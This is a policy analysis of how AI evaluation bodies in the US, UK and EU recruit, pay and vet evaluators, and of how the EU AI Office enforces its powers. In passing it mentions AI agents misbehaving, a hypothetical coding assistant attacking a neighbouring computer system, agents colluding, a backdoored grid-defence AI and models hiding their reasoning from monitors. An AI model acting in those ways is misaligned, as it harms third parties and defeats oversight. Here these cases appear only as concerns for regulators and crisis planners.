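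Hyperdimensional also recommends more funding, but suggests a modest role for the centre outside catastrophic risks. It argues that the centre should publish tools and guidelines that help others write tests, because nobody could write tests for every use of AI in the economy. One reader went further in a comment, arguing that a narrowly focused institute is more likely to succeed and that existing regulators should pay for most tests in their own industries.

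The number of tasks supports this argument. CAISI counted 17 tasks assigned to it by the AI Action Plan, or about one and a half employees per task. They range from evaluating Chinese models to helping with standards for secure data centres. Congress could fix the mismatch by cutting tasks instead of raising the budget. The strongest case is for keeping the tests that depend on secret knowledge, because nobody outside government can do them.

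A small centre does have to rely more on developers' own results for everything else, and it has little spare capacity in an emergency. AISI took three days to notice that its agents were misbehaving over a weekend in July. Keeping one qualified person on call at all times takes about five people working ordinary weeks, which would be a fifth of CAISI's staff. Automated monitoring would reduce the work, but someone would still have to respond to alerts. A budget of around IFP's $26 million therefore seems closer to a minimum than the present one, even for a centre that gives up half its missions.

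## The UK civil service skills framework and the AI Security Institute

The American centre has to fit its evaluators into job standards and pay scales written for the whole federal government. The UK has a similar framework for its digital staff, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, pays the institute's technical staff outside that framework.

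Government Digital and Data, the civil service profession for digital, data and technology staff, first published the framework in March 2017. The framework's full name is now the Government Digital and Data Profession Capability Framework, but many people still call it DDaT, from its old name, Digital, Data and Technology.

### Roles, skills and levels

Each role in the framework has its own skills and levels of seniority. At each level, a person should reach a set standard in each skill: awareness, working, practitioner or expert. Government Digital and Data's *Data scientist*, for example, lists eight skills, with levels from trainee to head of data science. In statistics, a trainee should be able to interpret results accurately, an associate to run statistical tests, a data scientist to build models for analysis and prediction, and a principal to criticise other people's analyses.

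An assessor could observe most of these behaviours, which makes them more useful for hiring than Policy Horizons Canada's general descriptions. But at the expert level, the framework's descriptions mix skill with seniority, since an expert programmer supervises junior analysts and an expert tester influences the organisation's decisions. An evaluation team also needs people who are very good at getting a model to show what it can do, and some of them won't want to set standards for others.

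The framework changes every three months. The Central Digital and Data Office added the machine-learning engineer role in August 2024 using a reasonable job analysis, which it describes in *How we’re continuously improving the Digital and Data Capability Framework* (2024). Its staff studied which AI roles were emerging in industry and interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in government. Specialists from six departments then drafted the role, and the office tested the draft with a survey and a private trial.

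The framework had no role for testing frontier AI as of August 2026. Its "digital evaluator" role seems to involve checking whether the government's own digital services work, since Government Digital and Data (2026) lists skills for it such as product and service monitoring. The Ministry of Justice got the analytics engineer role added to the framework by showing that it already recruited analytics engineers and that they did a different job from data engineers. AISI could make the same argument for evaluators.

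### The roles closest to an evaluator's

The framework roles closest to frontier AI evaluation are data scientist, machine-learning engineer and test engineer. Government Digital and Data's *Quality assurance test analyst* sets out six skills that test engineers also need. DSIT's *Senior ML / AI Engineer*, a job advert for another team in AISI's department, shows how an employer uses the machine-learning role. DSIT assesses candidates on four technical skills: programming, statistics, systems integration, and communicating between technical and non-technical people. The engineer keeps live AI products running, and DSIT stresses that the team does no research.

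| Evaluator's task | Closest framework skill | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Write a threat model | Test analysis, which includes identifying risks | How an attacker thinks |
| Build and run a test | Designing and executing tests; programming | Containing an agent that may act against outsiders |
| Elicit a model's full ability | None | The whole task |
| Analyse the results | Applied maths, statistics and scientific practices | Little, apart from experience of AI tests |
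| Find faults | Managing, reporting and resolving defects | Faults in the test itself, including ways to cheat |
| Revise the test | Researching and trying new test types | Re-scoring older models so that results stay comparable |
| Track AI progress | Statistical models for prediction | Giving probabilities and checking them later |
| Brief officials | Communicating between technical and non-technical people | Handling secret findings |

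The framework is strong on statistics, the clearest gap in the AISI and American job notices. It requires even associate data scientists to know hypothesis testing, and AISI could copy that requirement into its own notices almost unchanged.

The test roles also cover adaptation better than the foresight frameworks do. At the working standard, a tester researches and tries new techniques. A practitioner decides whether an approach needs to change, given the effort and risk. Testers also do exploratory testing, investigating a system without a fixed script, which is fairly close to expert red teaming.

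Like OPM's tester, a government tester normally wants the product to work and can start from its users' needs. The framework's largest gaps are therefore elicitation and threat modelling, the two tasks that most distinguish a frontier evaluator from other testers.

### How skills affect pay

Government departments set their own pay below the most senior grades, within limits set by the *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026). Many use the skills framework to decide who gets extra pay. The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* describes an allowance based on grade and assessed proficiency. In the scheme described in the department's *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?*, candidates rate themselves on six skills listed in the job advert, and a senior specialist reviews the ratings. Anyone at the "baseline" standard gets no allowance. HM Courts and Tribunals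 Service also uses the framework to decide whether a test engineer gets an allowance.

These allowances are modest. In May 2024 they were at most £10,000 a year, according to Civil Service World's *Government digital pay framework being revalorised to meet market trends*, though the government was recalculating them. Government Digital Service's *Test Engineer* (2026) offers £47,855 to £55,255 in London "based on capability", a difference of up to £7,400 between recruits.

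AISI's allowances are far larger. In its August 2026 notice for a scientist to test biological models, the AI Security Institute offered these amounts:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Employer's pension contribution (28.97% of base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
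| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

The top allowance of £70,395 is about seven times the 2024 maximum under the ordinary digital pay framework. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so a promotion between them raises only the allowance.

AISI says it pays outside the framework because the post needs deep expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. It used the same wording in an earlier notice, AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*. This reason fits the biology post only loosely, since AISI treats familiarity with AI safety frameworks as optional there. The main reason is probably that AI companies pay much more than the civil service.

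The exemption creates a sharp pay divide within DSIT, which includes AISI. DSIT offered a machine-learning engineer £54,415 to £64,995, and new civil servants normally start at the bottom of their range. Even the top of that range is £5 below what AISI's lowest-paid recruit would earn. Some of AISI's work, such as keeping test software running, needs much the same skills, so engineers elsewhere in DSIT have an obvious reason to apply.

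Paying outside the framework also makes the basis for pay harder to see. A Home Office applicant knows which six skills will determine the allowance. AISI bases pay on the scope of the role and the applicant's experience, but doesn't explain in its notice what separates level 4 from level 5, although their pay differs by £20,000. The institute could publish a description of each level without changing its pay.

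Another drawback is that the employer's pension contribution is based only on base salary. At level 7 the contribution is 15% of total pay, and it would be about £42,000 if the allowance counted. AISI's earlier notice quoted a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000 that included the allowance. Either AISI has changed its rule or someone filled in the template incorrectly, so applicants may want to ask which rule applies.

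Other departments may struggle to copy AISI's approach. The Cabinet Office said it would not consider departments' cases for capability-based pay in 2026–27, according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants to get 3.5% pay rise*.

### Similar work at lower pay

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised in June 2026 for a researcher to study how AI changes what attackers can do. The researcher would turn realistic threats into experiments, build prototypes and brief government partners, which closely resembles the work of AISI's cyber evaluators. The post required eligibility for developed vetting and offered £45,505 to £51,465 on a two-year contract. The top of that range was £13,535 below AISI's minimum.

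The comparison is imperfect because the posts may differ in seniority and have different office requirements. The Turing post requires as little as four days a month in the office, while AISI's biology post requires three days a week. But the Turing post was not an entry-level one, since the institute wanted practical skill in attacking systems, an ability to lead work independently and a record of research output.

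MI6's *Machine Learning Engineer* (2026) offered £63,823 at Higher Executive Officer, a fairly junior grade, for work at the foreign intelligence service. This is close to AISI's starting pay, so vetting doesn't explain the Turing Institute's low salary. The institute may have less money, or may expect to pay less for security skills than for machine learning. In either case, AISI can outbid it for people who are already helping the government understand AI attacks.

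The Turing notice describes one skill better than the civil service framework does. It lists the ability to translate an adversary's behaviour into testable hypotheses, which is most of threat modelling. The Alan Turing Institute also accepts certificates or practical experience instead of a degree, and counts results in hacking competitions as evidence. AISI could use both ideas for its cyber posts.

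### What AISI's selection steps can reveal

AISI puts applicants for the biology post through six steps. It describes each briefly, so the judgements below are inferences.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| CV and short questions | Relevant experience and past research | Which parts of a joint project the applicant did |
| Screening interview | Motivation and understanding of the job | Depth of technical skill |
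| Take-home technical test | Judgement in the applicant's own field | Whether someone else helped |
| Technical interview about the test | Whether the applicant understands and can defend the answer | How the applicant handles a test that goes wrong during a run |
| Behavioural interview | Communication, and how the applicant describes past disagreements | How the applicant behaves when a colleague is wrong |
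| 30-minute interview with senior leaders | Priorities, and the ability to be brief | Most technical skills |

The take-home test works well with an interview about it, because someone who relied on a friend or a chatbot will struggle to explain the choices. The interviewer could also test adaptation by revealing halfway through that a control in the test data had the wrong label, then asking which of the applicant's conclusions still hold.

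Several steps make sense when few applicants are suitable. Suppose 5% of applicants could do the job, and a test passes 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Among those who pass, the suitable share is:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%

A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise this to 77%. But the two tests together would reject 36% of suitable applicants, a serious loss when the country may have only a few dozen of them. AISI's technical interview isn't independent of the take-home test, so it probably adds less than this calculation suggests.

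For non-technical posts, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* tells applicants that they don't have to answer in STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which civil service interviewers often expect. This helps outsiders, since practice at STAR answers is a poor guide to whether someone can run an evaluation programme.

None of the six steps clearly tests elicitation or forecasting. AISI could add an elicitation exercise to the take-home test for its machine-learning posts. Assessing forecasting skill requires a longer record, so AISI would have to ask for past predictions on the application form.

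### Vetting and residency

Some applicants who could pass every test can't take the biology post because of its clearance rules, and a larger allowance doesn't help them. The post requires security check (SC) clearance, which normally means five years' residence in the UK, and then developed vetting, which typically means about ten. A scientist who came to Britain at 24 for a doctorate would usually have to wait until 34 for developed vetting. A British researcher who has spent the past six years at an AI company in San Francisco may not meet even the five-year rule.

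The Turing Institute describes a looser rule, under which time in another NATO country can count, so the researcher in San Francisco might qualify at the institute. But it warns that its partners' restrictions can exclude people because of their place of birth, previous nationalities or foreign connections. The institute would not process applications that omitted the applicant's nationality at birth or town of birth.

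AISI doesn't require the highest clearance for every post. Its earlier research scientist job required only a criminal record check and baseline personnel checks. However, the job was open only to certain nationalities, including UK, Irish and some Commonwealth and EU citizens, and AISI offered no visa sponsorship. An American at a leading AI company would generally have been ineligible. On its careers page, though, AISI says it can work with nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

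In the biology notice, AISI offers to sponsor people through vetting but lists existing clearance as an advantage. This favours people from defence and intelligence, few of whom have trained a frontier model. Many people who have trained one worked in California and have no clearance. AISI can hire from both groups and divide the work, but this makes evaluation harder. If an uncleared engineer isn't allowed to know why a step in a weapons process matters, a cleared colleague has to check that the test still measures that step.

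### Size and retention

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had over 100 technical staff and was growing quickly. That is several times the American centre's entire workforce, so the institute's pay and exemption from the usual rules seem to have helped it recruit.

Retention matters a great deal for a team whose tests need constant revision, and headcount doesn't measure it. To keep 100 technical posts filled, AISI would have to hire about 50 people a year if staff stayed two years on average, and 25 a year if they stayed four. Each replacement may also have to wait for vetting before seeing secret material.

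Between AISI's two notices, base salaries at levels 4 to 6 rose by roughly £4,900 to £5,800, but AISI cut allowances by the same amounts, so total pay did not change. The higher base brings a larger pension contribution. Still, the unchanged totals are a small warning sign, because if they also apply to existing staff, inflation reduces the real value of their pay. At 3% inflation, someone on £95,000 loses nearly £2,800 of purchasing power in a year. The notices give pay for new recruits, however, and AISI may treat existing staff more generously.

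AISI gives staff reasons to stay besides pay. They get plenty of computing power, access to models before release (rare outside the companies that develop them), and opportunities to publish (which the American centre's staff have recently lacked).

### Hiring from the companies under test

Some of AISI's senior staff used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. Its biology notice lists experience at a frontier AI company as an advantage. The worry is that such people will be too lenient when they evaluate their former employers' models.

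There is still a good case for hiring former employees of frontier AI developers. Someone who has helped train a frontier model knows which settings change its behaviour, how safety training can hide an ability, and which of a developer's claims deserve a closer look. Elicitation takes practice on expensive models, and few people outside the companies have had much of this practice. Without former employees, AISI would depend even more on the developers to explain their own systems.

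Shareholdings are the simplest conflict of interest to deal with, because an institute can require staff to disclose their shares and, if necessary, sell them, as in the US. AISI's job notice refers applicants to the Civil Service Code but doesn't mention shareholdings, though AISI may raise them later.

Conflicts of interest from future jobs are harder to manage than those from shareholdings. An evaluator who hopes to return to a company in two years has a reason to write less critically about its models, even after selling all their shares in it. AISI could require a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested, but this would put off some of the recruits it most wants. Someone who left a company on bad terms may be biased against it.

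Former employees of AI companies may also share the industry's assumptions about how AI will develop or which dangers matter, and disclosure forms don't reveal this. Hiring virologists, penetration testers and behavioural scientists, as AISI does, is a better remedy, provided they can overrule the machine-learning researchers on questions in their own fields.

AISI could bar former OpenAI staff from testing OpenAI's models, but it would lose the people most likely to find what others miss. It seems better to let them help with elicitation and have colleagues without ties to the company decide the scores and write the conclusions. AISI already tries to settle its scoring plan before a model arrives, which leaves less room for favouritism. With these safeguards, a ban on hiring from AI companies would probably do more harm than the conflicts of interest.

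### A framework for AI assurance staff

In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government planned a separate competency framework. Assurance means checking that an AI system meets stated requirements, often on behalf of a regulator or the company that uses the system. It is unclear whether the framework exists yet. Government Digital and Data's updates up to August 2026 don't add an assurance role. The closest change came in August 2026, when the data ethicist role was renamed "data and AI ethicist" and gained two new levels. But the framework is meant largely for private companies, so it could well be published elsewhere.

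Such a framework could help AISI if it covers independence and evidence. A private assessor whose client wants a good result faces some of the same pressure as an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill for access. Both need to declare their interests, record enough for others to check the result, and report unwelcome findings.

The assurance framework would probably help less with the technical work, because someone checking a recruitment tool for a bank can start from discrimination law and the bank's specification, while frontier AI evaluators have less to start from. Unless the framework covers threat modelling and elicitation, AISI will have to write the entries for those skills itself, and its own evaluators are the best people to interview about them.

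## The EU AI Office: evaluators who also enforce the law

AISI and the American centre can only advise on what they find. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can also order developers to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, and fine those that break the rules. Evaluators there need the skills covered so far, and their results must also withstand legal challenges from developers.

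### What the Commission can now do

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must assess and reduce systemic risks if their models are among the most advanced. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, such as cyber attacks, biological incidents and loss of control.

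The powers come from *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information | It must state the legal basis, purpose, information required and deadline |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint outside experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
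| Require measures (Article 93) | Make a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine a provider (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply |

The €15 million limit applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

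The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Evaluators at the AI Office therefore have to help decide whether a result with many caveats meets that legal standard, whereas AISI can publish such a result and let readers decide what it means.

The other big difference from AISI's position is that access is compulsory. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand source code, model weights and all the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set a deadline and a minimum speed. It must specify all this in a formal decision, so evaluators need to know what their test requires before it starts. AISI asks developers for a version of the model without the usual safety training. The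 regulation doesn't mention such a version, but if the provider's employees can use one, the Commission could probably demand it too, as long as the evaluators know to request it.

### One case, from complaint to decision

Suppose a European company builds a coding assistant on another company's model, and the assistant starts attacking a neighbouring computer system. The model's provider stated in its safety report that the model failed all ten attempts at a simulated network attack. The European company suspects the provider did not assess the risk properly.

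Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool excludes the rules for general-purpose models, so a company that builds on one must use a separate channel for such businesses. An engineer at the provider could instead report anonymously through the whistleblower tool. Whoever reads the complaint must then work out which duty the provider may have broken, because a model's bad behavior doesn't by itself prove a breach.

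The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue and then send a formal request for information. An engineer and a lawyer drafting that request together could ask for the exact model version, prompts, scaffold, token budget and transcripts of every test attempt, and explain why the Commission needs each of them. A lawyer working alone might ask for the safety report but miss these records. An engineer might ask for "everything about cyber testing", which would be easier to challenge if it went far beyond the request's stated purpose.

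Even the title of an information request needs a lawyer's attention. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office called its first requests "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that nobody has to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 also allows a fine for not complying with a request.

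If the provider's answer is insufficient, the AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model. The evaluators should first repeat the provider's test with the provider's own settings, then change one setting at a time. Otherwise the provider can blame any difference in results on the scaffold.

Suppose the model still fails all ten attempts with the original token budget but succeeds in four of ten with a larger one. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if the budget made no difference. The team should run more attempts before the Commission accuses the provider of a violation. If the effect persists, an engineer who knows what developers normally do and a lawyer who knows what the Act requires will need to decide whether a careful provider would have used the larger budget.

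Someone has to preserve the evidence by keeping the original transcripts, recording who has handled them, and storing a digital fingerprint of each file so that any later change can be detected. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging to keep the test confidential, in which case the Commission's own files may be the only full record. If the team finds a fault in the test halfway through, it can build a better version, but it has to keep the old one and explain which results came from which version.

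Under the European Commission's procedural rules, a document that contains malware counts as not received, but a provider's logs of a simulated cyberattack may well contain attack code. The Commission has to tell the sender when this happens and allow time to fix it. It would be better for a security engineer to agree on a safe way to transfer such files before the deadline.

To fine a provider, the Commission has to show more than that its model is dangerous. Testing can establish what the model can do, but evaluators also have to look for evidence that the provider's staff knew of the danger and ignored it, which may be in internal messages and earlier test results.

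The Commission then sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file unredacted, under strict conditions. These experts are paid to find mistakes, so the evaluators' notes must show them why the team ran the number of attempts it did, how it scored them, and why it left any out.

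The file may also contain secrets belonging to the company that complained, or to a rival whose model the team used as a baseline. If the Commission rejects a claim that information is secret, it must give the owner at least a week to object before disclosing it. Lawyers can run this procedure, but it may take an engineer to notice that a routine configuration file reveals how a company trains its models.

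Finally, the Commission can close the case, make the provider's promises binding, require measures or impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase. In an emergency, the Commission can act on an initial finding that the provider broke the law and order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The evaluators may then have to say within days how far a preliminary result can be trusted.

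A case can continue after the people who worked on it have left. Many of the office's new evaluators will have to leave after six years. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### Whom the Commission wants to hire

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts over 2027, budget permitting. The posts were for technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists in function group IV, and paralegals in function group III. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

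The technology specialists can come from ten fields:

- machine learning, including agents and large-scale training
- software engineering
- social science, including experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society
- security, from protecting model weights to judging a model's hacking ability
- AI safety, including evaluations, red teaming and jailbreaking
- technical project management
- auditing AI systems against legal requirements
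- particular risks, such as chemical and biological weapons or manipulation
- chips and computing infrastructure
- foresight and quantitative analysis

The last field covers horizon scanning, scenarios and forecasting, which the Canadian foresight framework leaves out. It also includes game theory, which could help the office predict how companies will respond to a new rule. But applicants need to match only one field or offer a useful mix, so forecasting is optional, as it was for AISI's Strategic Awareness team. The Commission doesn't name elicitation, although it lists red teaming and jailbreaking, which are closely related.

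The general staff categories reveal very little about this. A machine-learning researcher, a competition lawyer and an operations coordinator all belong to function group IV. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test. For a separate legal post in the same group, the European Commission (2026) also required a degree of at least three years. These conditions would suit almost any graduate job in Brussels, so recruiters have to use the job description and interview to identify evaluators.

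The job descriptions cover the legal side of enforcement better than the technical side:

| Enforcement skill | What the 2026 call asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a lawful request | Lawyers with two or three years' relevant experience, including hands-on compliance work or investigations | Any sign that engineers will help with the drafting |
| Preserving evidence | Paralegals who organise evidence and check records | Digital forensics |
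| Documenting a method | Auditors, and people who can explain technical ideas clearly | Statistics, except in a few specialist fields |
| Protecting trade secrets | Security specialists who can protect model weights | Judging which technical details are commercially sensitive |
| Joint work by lawyers and engineers | Mixed case teams | Experience of working in one |

The most serious gap is in forensic skills. A paralegal can keep a case file in order without knowing whether someone altered a transcript before it arrived. The security or software specialists may have forensic training, but the office would have to ask about it in interviews.

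For technology specialists, experience of regulatory enforcement is only "an asset". That seems right, since people who can test frontier models are already scarce, but it means the office has to teach them to write for a court. The legal post had a nine-month probation period, standard for contract staff in function group IV, so a new evaluator who passes probation has three months left on the first contract. Even if nobody resigns, a group of 40 people who can each stay at most six years will need about seven replacements a year on average.

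### Appointing outside evaluators

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, use a procurement procedure, or appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. The panel has 60 independent AI experts and can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission considers shared owners, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because developers are the main customers for this kind of testing. The Commission also has to consider whether it has appointed the expert before, so each appointment can make an expert look less independent.

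A provider can object to the chosen expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The clause containing this rule cites the wrong paragraph of the regulation. A court would probably ignore the error, but a provider's lawyers will look for mistakes like this in a case file.

Even when it uses outside experts, the Commission needs technical staff to specify the tests, check the experts' security arrangements, and understand the results well enough to defend them after the experts have left.

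### A long search for senior staff

The office had 100 staff in May 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 that autumn, including many who promote AI instead of policing it. In a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 were in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that by the end of July, a Commission official put the total at 145, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance.

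In late 2024, the Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser, the office's top scientific post, to concentrate on testing and evaluation. It received dozens of applications but did not announce an appointment until about 20 months later, around the start of enforcement in August 2026. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, had urged it to hire from outside the Commission, partly because a weak appointment would put off other scientists. It chose Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford.

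The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. This could work well, since the unit needs someone who knows how to get a decision through the Commission, as long as he listens to the adviser on whether a test result is sound.

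Transformer attributes the slow recruitment to several causes. Advertised salaries were about $55,000 to $120,000 and lightly taxed. That is good pay in most fields but far below what AI companies offer. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule and pressure to balance nationalities shrank an already small pool of candidates, and many European specialists prefer to live in London, Paris or the United States. At least two of the office's staff left for AISI in 2025, though the office has also hired from AISI and Google.

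The 2026 call does little to address these problems. It keeps the citizenship rule and offers one-year contracts to people who could have permanent jobs elsewhere. Someone drawn to public service may accept lower pay, but moving a family to Brussels is harder to justify when only one year is guaranteed.

### Whether the office can enforce the rules

Critics say the office has too few people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Her count may exclude one of the two units that do most of this work. Together the units have 72 people, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200.

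The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which are probably most of the roughly 40 in the call for contract staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes them as an expansion already under way, but the posts still depended on the 2027 budget. Even if all 38 people joined the two units, the total would be 110, a little over half the number Voss wanted.

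A second criticism is that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued this in an open letter, which asked for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. It also says that it has the structures and competencies for enforcement. Starting with dialogue is sensible for a small office, because a provider that is still talking may fix a problem faster than one that is preparing its defence.

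But the office can't tell from dialogue whether a provider's test was any good. It needs to run the test itself, and in September 2026 it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). So the claim that the office already has the competencies seems premature, at least for the most demanding evaluations.

The office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and the 29th according to Mondaq. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that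 new models are becoming harder to monitor, which affects whether its evaluators can trust a model's written reasoning.

The Commission doesn't appear to have compelled an evaluation, required a measure or imposed a fine under these powers yet. This doesn't prove the critics right, because four months is a short time for a case like the one above. Recruitment is a better reason to worry. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, but most of the new staff probably won't have started work when those six months end in early February 2027.

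## Staffing a small team and borrowing expertise

A government that can't hire evaluators in time may have to borrow them. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI, a US think tank, looks at how the federal government could bring in outside specialists within days or weeks of an AI-related security crisis. It argues that keeping hundreds of them on the payroll would cost too much and that most of the people who know the newest models best work outside government.

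### Whom a crisis would call for

The institute sorts these specialists into eight categories. It also describes seven possible crises, such as the theft of a model that can help design pathogens, and lists the categories each one would require. Counting those lists shows which skills come up most:

| Category | Example of the work | Crises that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Finding out what a stolen model can do | 7 |
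| Foundational research and safety engineering | Working out why a model hides its reasoning | 6 |
| Multi-agent safety | Stopping several agents from colluding | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Shutting down a running model safely | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Removing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing contaminated training data | 4 |
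| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking security controls against official standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Making a model harder to jailbreak | 0 |

Evaluators are the only people needed in all seven crises, which is a good reason for a government to employ some permanently. I wouldn't read much into the bottom of the table, because one of the crises begins with a jailbreak, yet the institute doesn't list application-layer security for it. The categories also overlap. An appendix adds a ninth category, security engineering, which includes storing model weights securely, a job listed under adversarial defence in the main text.

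### AI security categories and general competency lists

An agency can use the institute's categories to decide which experts to call, whereas Policy Horizons Canada's ten foresight competencies could apply to almost any policy job. In one of the crises, operators suspect that the AI system defending the power grid contains a backdoor. Someone who excels at sensemaking and systems thinking might well suspect the same thing, but couldn't find the backdoor.

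Unlike the Canadian framework, the institute's list has no proficiency levels, so "model evaluation" could cover both a person who can run a standard benchmark and one who can tell why a model failed it. The list suits the institute's purpose of helping agencies record the expertise they already have, but an agency would have to add levels to use it for hiring.

The list also leaves out statistics, forecasting and communication, and it includes capability testing but not elicitation. The institute reasonably leaves biology and crisis coordination to other members of the response team, but communication is harder to delegate. In another crisis, a military AI system raises false threat alerts, and commanders have to decide whether to override it. An expert who discovers that the system has drifted during months of learning on live data has to explain this to people who may have only minutes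 to act.

### Routes into government

The institute compares several legal routes for bringing people in, and recommends creating a new one, a reserve corps.

| Route | Who can come | Likely speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, in effect a secondment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes AI companies |
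| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any employer | Can be quick, but internal reviews may slow it | They can't do work that regular staff already do |
| "Critical hiring need" appointment | People from any employer | Possibly days or a couple of weeks | Lasts at most 60 days in a year |
| Order under an existing contract | The contractor's staff | Weeks, or up to two months | Someone must have set up the contract well beforehand |
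| Proposed AI reserve corps | Specialists from any sector, cleared in advance | Rapid, if it works as planned | Needs money and regular exercises |

The restriction on consultants may prevent the US testing centre, CAISI, from bringing in more evaluators as consultants, because it already employs evaluators.

An employer that lends experts on secondment can end the arrangement at any time, and is most likely to want them back in a crisis. But the employer can also keep paying their salaries, so a secondment may cost the government almost nothing.

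Appointing someone quickly doesn't help much if they lack the clearance to see the evidence. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only US citizens qualify, which rules out many AI specialists working in the country. Illegal drug use in the past year often disqualifies applicants too, and marijuana is still illegal under federal law even where a state allows it.

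The government can avoid these delays in a crisis by clearing reservists in advance. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 100 reservists would cost more than $500,000. That seems worth spending to avoid starting the paperwork during an attack.

Conflicts of interest are harder to settle in advance. The institute wants reservists to serve as "special government employees", a status for people who work up to 130 days a year. Their usual employers could keep paying them, and some ethics rules would be looser. But criminal law would still bar them from working on matters that directly affect their own finances. An engineer with shares in an AI company would therefore probably need a waiver to investigate that company's model, even if they understood it better than anyone else.

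Contractors mostly escape these personal rules, though agencies still have to stop a contracting company from using its position to win further work.

Hiring also requires someone who can recognise a good candidate. Federal hiring teams are often understaffed and may know little about AI, and some excellent researchers have no advanced degree to list on an application.

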